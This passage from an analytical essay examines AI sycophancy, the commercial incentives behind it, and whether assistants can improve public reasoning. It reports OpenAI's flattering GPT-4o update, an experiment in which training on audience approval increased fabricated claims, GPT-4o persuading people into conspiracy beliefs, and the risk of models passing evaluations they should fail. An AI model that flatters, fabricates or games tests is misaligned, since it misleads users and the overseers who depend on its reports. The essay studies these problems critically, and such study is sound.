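2δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 3

which means that δ must be at least 0.6. Patient firms could therefore stay candid without a regulator, but only if each can tell when the other has started to flatter. That is difficult when the change is a slight shift in tone, and it gets harder with every new competitor.

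The table omits effects on the public. Firms earning 8 each from mutual flattery would have reason to welcome a common standard. If they earned 11 each, only outsiders would lose, and the firms would have reason to resist a standard.

### How assistants make money

Whether flattery is profitable depends partly on what customers pay for. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people accomplish what they came to do. But the company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and it expects people who get real help to subscribe "for the long haul".

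A flat subscription gives a developer little reason to keep the shopkeeper chatting, because each extra message uses computing power and brings in no extra money. The developer does have a strong reason to get him to renew. He may renew because the assistant is useful or because it is pleasant, and the developer can't tell which from his payment.

Advertising lets developers earn money from each extra conversation. In January 2026, OpenAI announced its plans for ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) and promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would not optimise for time spent. The first ads appeared in the United States on 9 February, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults see them on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not on more expensive plans. OpenAI chose ads based on the topic of the conversation,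 the user's past chats and the ads the user had responded to before. During the test, it kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users and its ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. The ads had reached 89 countries by October, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) later reported that OpenAI's finance chief put the rate at $3 billion a year. That rate followed a spike in holiday shopping, however, and may not last.

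In most of these campaigns, advertisers pay by the click or bid for results such as sales. Digiday's *In graphic detail* (2026) cites an analyst firm's estimate of about $5 a click, which the firm thinks may be too high. At that price, two clicks a month would bring in more than a Go subscriber pays. OpenAI could also show more ads, since fewer than half of eligible users in the United States and Britain see any.

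These payments favour conversations about shopping. OpenAI would earn nothing directly from praising the shopkeeper's letter as long as it shows no ads beside political conversations. It might still earn money indirectly if he enjoyed the praise and came back a week later to ask about a new till.

Google is also putting ads in AI Mode, a version of its search engine that answers in conversation. According to Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%*, Google began testing them in May 2025 and is now expanding them beyond the United States. It plans to add sponsored recommendations inside AI-generated answers, which would put the advertisement closer to the advice than OpenAI's labelled boxes do.

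The companies' statements establish a motive. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes how adoption drives revenue, which pays for the next round of computing power. But the claim that advertising will make answers more flattering is still a prediction. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak reassurance, partly because the company did the measuring and partly because trust is the wrong measure. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted an approving chatbot more than a disapproving one, so a drift towards flattery could raise the trust score.

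The gradual launch of ads would allow a better test. OpenAI introduced them in different countries at different times and kept them off its more expensive plans, so researchers could send the same requests from accounts with and without ads and compare how often the answers are flattering. A difference would be strong evidence that advertising had changed the product. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it had not, because OpenAI may train one model for everybody, in which case pressure from advertising would change the answers on every plan.

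### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a developer making its assistant more sycophantic happened before ChatGPT had any ads. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, and withdrew it within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the details.

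OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used memory. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

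An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement with a false belief, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 1 point higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, corrections score 0.2 higher overall. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, agreement scores 0.1 higher. Under the formula for preference training with β at 2, a model that started out endorsing the belief 30% of the time would end up endorsing it 22% of the time with the old weights and 34% with the new ones.

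The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, and the small share of users who were given the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried it by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had researchers working on related questions, such as emotional reliance, but the tests it required before launch did not include one for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, giving more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease.

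The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

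The launch decision shows commercial selection inside a company. Experts had doubts about the version, but OpenAI launched it because users liked it. The company's posts give no figures for the trial, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users approved or whether their approval would have lasted.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the model is harder to interpret. If competition forced developers to maximise flattery, we would expect OpenAI to have kept a model that had done well with users. It may have acted from principle, or because it expected such a fawning assistant to drive customers away. Either way, the episode suggests a limit to how much flattery a large developer will sell. It doesn't show that candour is profitable, because OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o rather than to a candid assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann later found clear sycophancy in an ordinary chatbot that ran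 partly on GPT-4o.

### Why users wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It quickly backed down, according to Willison (2025) in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. In response to loud complaints from users, Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman admitted that removing models people depended on in their work without warning had been a mistake, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

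OpenAI (2026) recalled that users had asked for GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and for time to move creative work to another model. Their complaints don't prove that people want sycophancy. An assistant can be warm without agreeing, and the version they missed was not the April update, which had been gone for three months. Some users probably missed being agreed with too, but we can't tell from the complaints how many.

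OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the demand, because free users had not been offered the choice and GPT-4o was no longer the default. It could also still be a lot of people, since 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users Willison mentions would be 700,000. Days before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people trying to recreate the model for themselves. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that the original remained available through the company's programming interface, so outside developers could still build on it.

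A developer can therefore reverse a design for hundreds of millions of people in a day, while no government could rebuild a car-dependent city that quickly. But reversing a design gets harder as people get used to it. OpenAI withdrew the April update after a few days. GPT-4o itself had been in ChatGPT for fifteen months when OpenAI first tried to remove it, and the company needed another six months to remove it completely. This looks like a small case of what Hughes called technological momentum, except that the inertia came from users' attachment to the model and not from money invested in equipment.

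OpenAI said that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o had directly influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These controls could let people choose a friendly tone without getting false agreement, provided that increasing the warmth doesn't change the substance of the answers.

### What happens when models train to win an audience

The GPT-4o episode is a single case, reported by the company responsible. El and Zou ran a controlled experiment on the same kind of pressure. Their paper's title refers to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

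El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text. GPT-4o-mini played twenty readers with different life stories, who commented on the versions and chose one, and the model then trained on the winner. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked texts about 1,024 new items for five kinds of harm.

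| Harm | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Populism in elections | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
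| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten cases, even though El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned that material. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article reported at least 78.

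The result that attracts the most attention is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. That figure is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, while its posts became more popular with the simulated readers. El and Zou report an average increase of 71.1% for this harm, but they averaged the percentage changes, so Qwen's very low starting rate has a large influence on the result. Averaging the rates themselves gives a rise from 4.7% to 5.2%.

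The abstract's other comparisons combine results from different models. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from Llama models trained by different methods. In the run with the larger sales gain, misrepresentation rose only from 2.28% to 2.41%. The "increase in sales" means that the trained model's pitch beat the untrained model's about 56% of the time, where 50% would be a tie, and is not a count of sales. The election figures combine a gain in votes by Llama with increases in disinformation and populism by Qwen.

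El and Zou did check one result on real people. Participants preferred a trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, which closely matches the simulation. But that model's rate of misrepresentation was only about a third of a percentage point higher than before training. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, those pitches would account for only about a third of a point of the six-point gain. Unless the AI judge missed many misleading pitches, most of the gain came from something other than deception, and a developer could have thrown out the misleading pitches and kept nearly all of it. If so, developers can often refuse the bargain in the paper's title with little loss in sales appeal.

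The simulated audience has other limits. Its members only chose between two texts, so they never received a watch case made of the wrong material, asked for a refund or warned a friend. El and Zou acknowledge that real readers may know enough to penalise an invented fact. The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the life stories with demographic details such as age and income, populism and misrepresentation still rose, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

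The experiment also involved no competing firms. Each model trained on the more popular of its own texts, which is closer to OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than to rivalry between companies. The models wrote advertisements and posts rather than answering a user's questions, and El and Zou did not measure sycophancy. Their experiment shows that training on an audience's approval can increase falsehood as a side effect, but does not always do so.

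When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's service, OpenAI rejected the job because it involved election content. They met no such restriction for sales or social media. OpenAI was therefore willing to turn away some business, at least on the subject where the reputational risk was probably greatest.

### Does competition make assistants more alike?

In theory, competition could also either increase or reduce homogenisation. Suppose 70 of every 100 users want one style of answer, 30 want another, and people use an assistant only if it offers their style. Two firms that both serve the majority get 35 users each. A firm that switched to the minority would get only 30, so neither switches, and the minority has no assistant it wants to use. If a third firm also serves the majority, each gets only about 23 users, and one of the three would do better by serving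 the minority. Two competitors can therefore offer less variety than users want, and further competition can increase it. If the minority would accept the majority's style when nothing else is available, there must be a fourth firm before any of them gains by switching.

According to *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026), Raghavan reached a similar conclusion in 2024. He found that competitive pressure often reduces diversity, though stronger competition partly offsets this, and that a model that performs well alone may do badly against rivals.

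Many products, such as the design service Canva, rent AI models from other companies. Wei and colleagues add such platforms to the market and have them choose from a shared pool of models. They assume that each group of users goes to the platform whose model scores highest for that group. A platform's payoff is its share of each group multiplied by its score for that group.

In one of their examples, two platforms serve two groups of equal size. Model 1 scores 0.90 for group A and 0.35 for group B, while model 2 scores 0.85 and 0.80. One platform picks model 1 and attracts group A, which gives it a payoff of ½ × 0.90 = 0.45. The other picks model 2 and attracts group B, for a payoff of 0.40. Neither platform would gain by switching to the other's model, and users get an average quality of 0.85. Model 1 stays in use despite its much lower average score because group A prefers it.

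Then a third model enters the pool. Both platforms adopt it, and average quality falls to 0.84. Scores of 0.91 for group A and 0.77 for group B would produce this result. The platform serving group A switches first, because 0.91 beats 0.90. The other platform then switches too, because sharing both groups gives it 0.42, compared with 0.40 for keeping group B to itself. Quality for group B falls from 0.80 to 0.77, and every user now gets the same model. The example is built to produce this small loss, so it shows only that a larger choice of models can leave users with less variety and slightly worse service. In some versions of the game, the platforms keep switching models in an endless cycle.

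These are predictions about markets, not observations of one. Jiang and colleagues found that models from rival companies give similar answers, but shared training text could cause that even without competition, and nobody has separated the effects of the two.

The theory does improve on the two-firm game by allowing users to differ. A candid assistant can survive without winning the average customer if a large enough group clearly prefers it, such as people who lose money when their advice is wrong. But public reasoning would benefit less than this suggests. The councillor might choose the candid assistant while the shopkeeper chooses the flattering one, and the shopkeeper's letter would still contain the same outdated figure.

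## Can an AI system be designed to improve public reasoning?

A candid assistant would only avoid misleading the shopkeeper. A stronger counterexample to the claim that any usable AI system damages public reasoning would be a system that left people reasoning better than they did without it. The mathematics tutor that gave hints prevented a loss but produced no measurable gain, so it doesn't qualify. Two lines of research have tried to improve reasoning, one by helping divided groups find common ground and the other by arguing people out of conspiracy theories.

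### A mediator for divided groups

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The system works like a mediator who talks to each party in private. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in Britain in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

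Typically, five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs. A reward model then predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election. The participants see the leading drafts, rank them, and privately criticise the winner. The system writes new drafts in response, and the participants vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

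The voting rule affects which statements win. Suppose five residents consider three drafts: scrap the bus lane, run it only outside delivery hours, or build it as planned.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Scrap it | Limited hours | Build it |
| 2 | Build it | Limited hours | Scrap it |
| 1 | Limited hours | Scrap it | Build it |

The limited-hours draft has the fewest first-choice votes, but it beats each of the other drafts head-to-head by three votes to two. A ranked method such as the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine can use, therefore selects it.

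*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers removed parts of the system in turn, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements. The election relies on predicted approval, which can make an ordinary assistant sycophantic, but in a group, a draft that flatters the shopkeeper loses the cyclist's vote. A draft might still win by being vague, but outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than ones written by people.

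Those human statements came from 75 groups in which one member, given some training and promised a bonus, acted as mediator. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateur mediators. According to the 2024 article's summary, outside judges also rated the machine's statements higher for perceived fairness, but the detailed results show no significant difference in how fairly they thought the statements summarised opinions.

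The round of criticism helped. Members preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. To test whether they favoured it just because they had worked on it, the researchers gave another set of groups some revisions that ignored their criticisms. These members ranked the revisions that used their criticisms higher.

The process also brought opinions closer together. Agreement, measured as the share of a group on one side of a question minus the share on the other, rose by about eight percentage points. The proportion of unanimous groups in the first set rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. So mediation made a difference, but AI may not have been essential to it, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence where the human mediator's statement had won.

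Convergence like this could silence minorities. In divided groups, 29% of people on average held the minority view. The first statements gave that view a weight of 29%, and the revised statements gave it 36%, perhaps because the minority had more to criticise. Even so, people moved towards the majority view more often than towards the minority view.

In a further trial, closer to real politics, two hundred people chosen to represent the British population met online for three weekly sessions and discussed nine questions. On five of the questions, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across the groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not move. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the machine's statements and the direction of the groups' shifts. But the sessions left out the expert testimony and fact-finding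 of a normal citizens' assembly, and the machine can't check facts, so if all five residents believe the shopkeeper's outdated trade figure, their statement may well include it.

### Is agreement the right goal?

Critics have mostly objected to the machine's purpose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of target, training data and voting method implies a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but says AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Private messages to a mediator do little to support those relationships.

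Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. It can describe a disagreement in a way everyone considers fair, which would be useful to a council. But the experiments end with people approving a statement, so they can't show whether a council that read it would make a better decision.

The researchers tested only small groups, though they expect newer models to handle hundreds of opinions at once. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that the remaining limit is the participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

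### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

The other line of research tries to correct false beliefs. Many psychologists thought that evidence couldn't shift belief in conspiracy theories because those beliefs met emotional needs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the evidence was too general.

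In one study, participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and their evidence for it. A language model summarized this in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI system that argued against the theory with evidence that addressed their reasons, and rated the statement again. Belief fell substantially, and the reduction was still present two months later. A fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 99.2% true and the rest misleading, according to Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind*.

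The study's data page, *Data from* (2024), added correction data in September 2026 and now lists 2,044 participants in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original article. This correction makes new data more valuable. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two new experiments with 2,193 people. The first changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out what made it work.

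| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without it, the AI relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals, which had little effect. The experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about six or seven points, so warmth or a neutral manner may still help somewhat. But an honest version, which tells people what it is doing or aims only to inform them, apparently loses little of the benefit.

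The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and included a control group that talked about something else, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation, 11.8 points after a single tailored message, and 1.4 points in the control group.

Other studies have tested whether people were simply deferring to a machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the method also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* applied the design to medical conspiracies with a different company's model, Claude Sonnet 4, and concluded that the chatbots succeeded even though people knew they were AI.

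The effect is easy to exaggerate. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing the theory ended up leaning against it, so most remained believers. The psychologist Robbie Sutton made a similar point about the original study in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, and argued that people still had the needs that drew them to the theories. He compared conspiracy theories to junk food because they don't satisfy those needs.

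Correcting someone's belief also doesn't necessarily improve their reasoning. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* tested an approach that leaves more of the reasoning to the user. When the chatbot prompted people to reflect on the uncertainties in their own theory, their conviction weakened too. This approach resembles the tutor that gave hints, and it may suit questions like the bus lane, where nobody can supply a correct answer in advance.

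### The same abilities can mislead

The same AI system can argue people out of a conspiracy theory or into one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) instructed GPT-4o, with its standard safeguards in place, to do each. On average, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it. However, belief fell by at least 40 points for 16% of people when the model argued against a theory, and rose by that much for 7% when it argued for one. A corrective conversation afterwards could undo the damage, but someone using AI to spread propaganda wouldn't provide one.

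Political persuasion seems to work the same way. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Tailoring arguments to the individual increased the persuasive effect by less than one percentage point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidates at each turn. This increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 percentage points.

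But several of these methods also made the models less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Using the reward model to select replies reduced accuracy by about two percentage points. Nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate under the combination of methods that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive.

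The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, however. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by almost five points and left their persuasiveness about the same. The more persuasive models in these experiments were therefore less accurate because developers and researchers had pushed for persuasion. A developer who also rewarded accuracy might lose little persuasiveness.

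A model may more easily stay accurate when debunking conspiracy theories, because most of the evidence is against them. In a debate over a tax, a model told to produce dozens of facts for one position may run out of good ones.

### Can experts do better than AI?

If skilled people could out-argue AI, they could effectively counter misleading systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with four kinds of human persuader. It measured how much each changed people's agreement with a policy, relative to a conversation on an unrelated topic.

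| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Many returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they were still 4.1 points behind the AI. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21p, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by about 7p.

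Speed and volume explain much of the AI's lead. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When limited to a similar length and pace, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

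Listeners were poor judges of those claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

This complicates the encouraging results on conspiracy theories. People respond to evidence, as Costello and colleagues argue, but they also respond to claims that only look like evidence. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory after hearing many accurate facts may have been no more able to check them than someone who adopts one after hearing many false claims. Whether the conversation helps depends heavily on who designed the system and what goal they chose for it.

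The political effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation therefore does little lasting harm or good on most political issues, but people talk to assistants repeatedly.

### What developers tell their models to do

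Developers of general assistants also write down goals for them. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which it has revised several times since 2024, and Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both companies use these documents to train their models and to inform the public.

The two documents largely agree on flattery. The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy says the facts in an answer shouldn't change because the user has revealed an opinion. It also says that anyone who asks for criticism of their work should get a firm sounding board, not just praise. Anthropic's constitution also tells Claude not to flatter, and lets it choose what to emphasise out of kindness only if doing so doesn't deceive. Both documents would require the shopkeeper's assistant to mention that his figure is out of date.

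On contested questions, the Model Spec asks for a fair account of the significant views, giving each attention in proportion to the evidence for it. The constitution also asks for balance, and says that Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. But it warns against false balance, so Claude should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. The bus lane question calls for both approaches, because evidence can help show how the lane affects trade but not how much that effect matters relative to safer cycling.

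The two documents differ more on independent thinking. OpenAI's main concern is that the assistant could steer people, so it must not pursue an agenda of its own, including by hiding facts or emphasising them selectively. Anthropic adds a concern about dependence, and judges reliance on Claude by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants working code may be happy not to learn how to write it, but a student may want to learn. The constitution also notes that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its views could affect society far more than if one person did the same. This is close to the worry about homogenisation, though the constitution doesn't tell Claude to give different people different ideas.

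### Do the models comply?

A written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy, two months before the company released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

Independent tests since then show that models vary widely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that some models almost never agreed inappropriately, while others did so nearly half the time. Some developers therefore come much closer than others to meeting the standards in both documents. But every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured the user's leaning, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on selective emphasis.

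Neither team was trying to audit these documents. Conlon and Schwardmann's measure counts points that support the user's leaning even when that leaning is right, and the artificial messages in the other test may not resemble ordinary requests. A low score also does not prove that a written standard caused the good behaviour, because companies differ in their data, models and training methods too. A proper audit would test each rule with cases in both directions and repeat the tests whenever the company changed the model.

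### Too much disagreement

Testing in both directions matters because a developer can reduce sycophancy by making an assistant object to everything. Suppose eight in ten claims in the shopkeeper's letters are true. A contrarian assistant challenges 90% of the false claims and 40% of the true ones. For every ten claims, it makes an average of 1.8 justified objections and 3.2 mistaken ones, so 36% of its objections are right. A more careful assistant challenges 60% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. It makes an average of 1.2 justified objections and 0.4 mistaken ones, so 75% are right.

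A test that penalized only agreement with false claims would rank the contrarian first. But the shopkeeper would soon learn to ignore the contrarian, even when it was right about the trade figure. Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle hints at this problem, since the contradicting chatbot lowered people's confidence without reliably helping them find the rule.

Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement only when the user's belief is false, but any mistake about which beliefs are false will produce either flattery or needless disagreement. An assistant that isn't sure about the trade figure could ask the shopkeeper where it came from, which would be more useful than praising or disputing it.

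### From experiments to everyday assistants

The Habermas Machine and the debunking chatbots show that AI can improve parts of public reasoning. But both are special-purpose systems, and the strong claim is mainly about general-purpose assistants. There is some evidence about those too. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot reduced errors on economic questions despite its sycophancy, and the leading models that Hewitt and colleagues tested moved policy opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls had. So the claim that every usable assistant makes people's judgements worse is false, at least for single conversations on such subjects.

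It is less clear that people would choose these benefits. The conspiracy believers had signed up for a paid study without knowing its subject. The political conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such sustained engagement would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. People can visit a public version of the debunking chatbot, but *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025) observes that its landing page invites them to test their beliefs against an AI, as if keeping the belief meant winning. Its visitors may be people who enjoy arguing or already have doubts.

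The user of a general assistant also sets the task. Researchers told the debunking chatbot to examine the believer's reasons, while the shopkeeper asks for help with a letter. The version of the chatbot that only informed people worked about as well as the one that tried to persuade them. This is encouraging, because an assistant could correct the trade figure while helping with the letter. But if he wants the letter to leave out inconvenient facts, he can say so or use another assistant.

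A longer trial could give regular users an assistant that corrects errors, offers varied ideas and asks for their view first. Users would be free to switch to another assistant. After some months, researchers could test how well these users argued about a new question without AI, and count how many had kept the assistant. A council could more easily run its bus-lane consultation through a mediator and have the shopkeeper and the cyclist respond to the same draft, if both were willing to take the time.

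## Can rules and institutions change the incentives?

A council can choose how to run its consultation, but not which assistants residents use to write their letters. How those assistants behave depends on what developers find profitable. In the game between two firms, both chose candour once flattery cost them more than 3 units. Fines or lost sales could impose that cost, but only if somebody can detect the flattery and the firm can't cheaply avoid paying. Because nobody has tried most of the proposals on assistants, much of the evidence comes from other industries, especially social media.

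### Release tests and audits

A regulator could require a model to pass a test for sycophancy before release. Failing would delay the launch and cost the developer revenue, even if users liked the model. Such a test might have stopped OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which did not have to pass one.

The examiners could test for flattery without knowing who is right about the bus lane. They could ask for help with the same letter, once as the shopkeeper and once as the cyclist, and compare the facts in the replies. Suppose the assistant says the trade figure is out of date in 80% of its replies to the cyclist but only 30% of its replies to the shopkeeper. That 50-point gap would be evidence of flattery. However, an assistant that misled both of them equally would get a perfect score on this test.

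Firms can also cheat on tests. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when a laboratory emissions test was under way and turned the pollution controls fully on, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A language model could pass a test without its developer intending to cheat, because published questions tend to end up in training data. Examiners would have to keep their questions secret, replace them often and check how the model behaves in ordinary use.

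Independent audits could do some of this checking, but it matters who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had complied, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI developer that hires its own auditor would repeat the arrangement that failed. Sycophancy is also harder to measure than particulate pollution, so auditors would have more room to be lenient.

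### Liability and loyalty

Liability makes a firm pay after the harm has happened. Its average cost to the firm is the chance of paying multiplied by the amount. If a firm that uses flattery expects to lose a case one year in twenty, damages have to exceed 60 units before flattery costs it more than 3 units a year.

American courts have begun to hear such claims. A mother sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the lawsuit to go ahead. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never reached a verdict on whether the chatbot's design was defective. Lawsuits like this give developers a reason to prevent the worst harm to individuals, but little reason to prevent errors like the outdated figure in the shopkeeper's letter. The councillor who wasted an afternoon on that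 figure has no loss that a court would recognise.

A duty of loyalty would cover milder harms. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed one in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). It would bar companies that people trust with their data from designing products against those people's best interests, even if the users had clicked "agree". Lina Khan and David Pozen had already criticised a similar idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), arguing that company directors also owe duties to shareholders, who profit from the practices that harm users.

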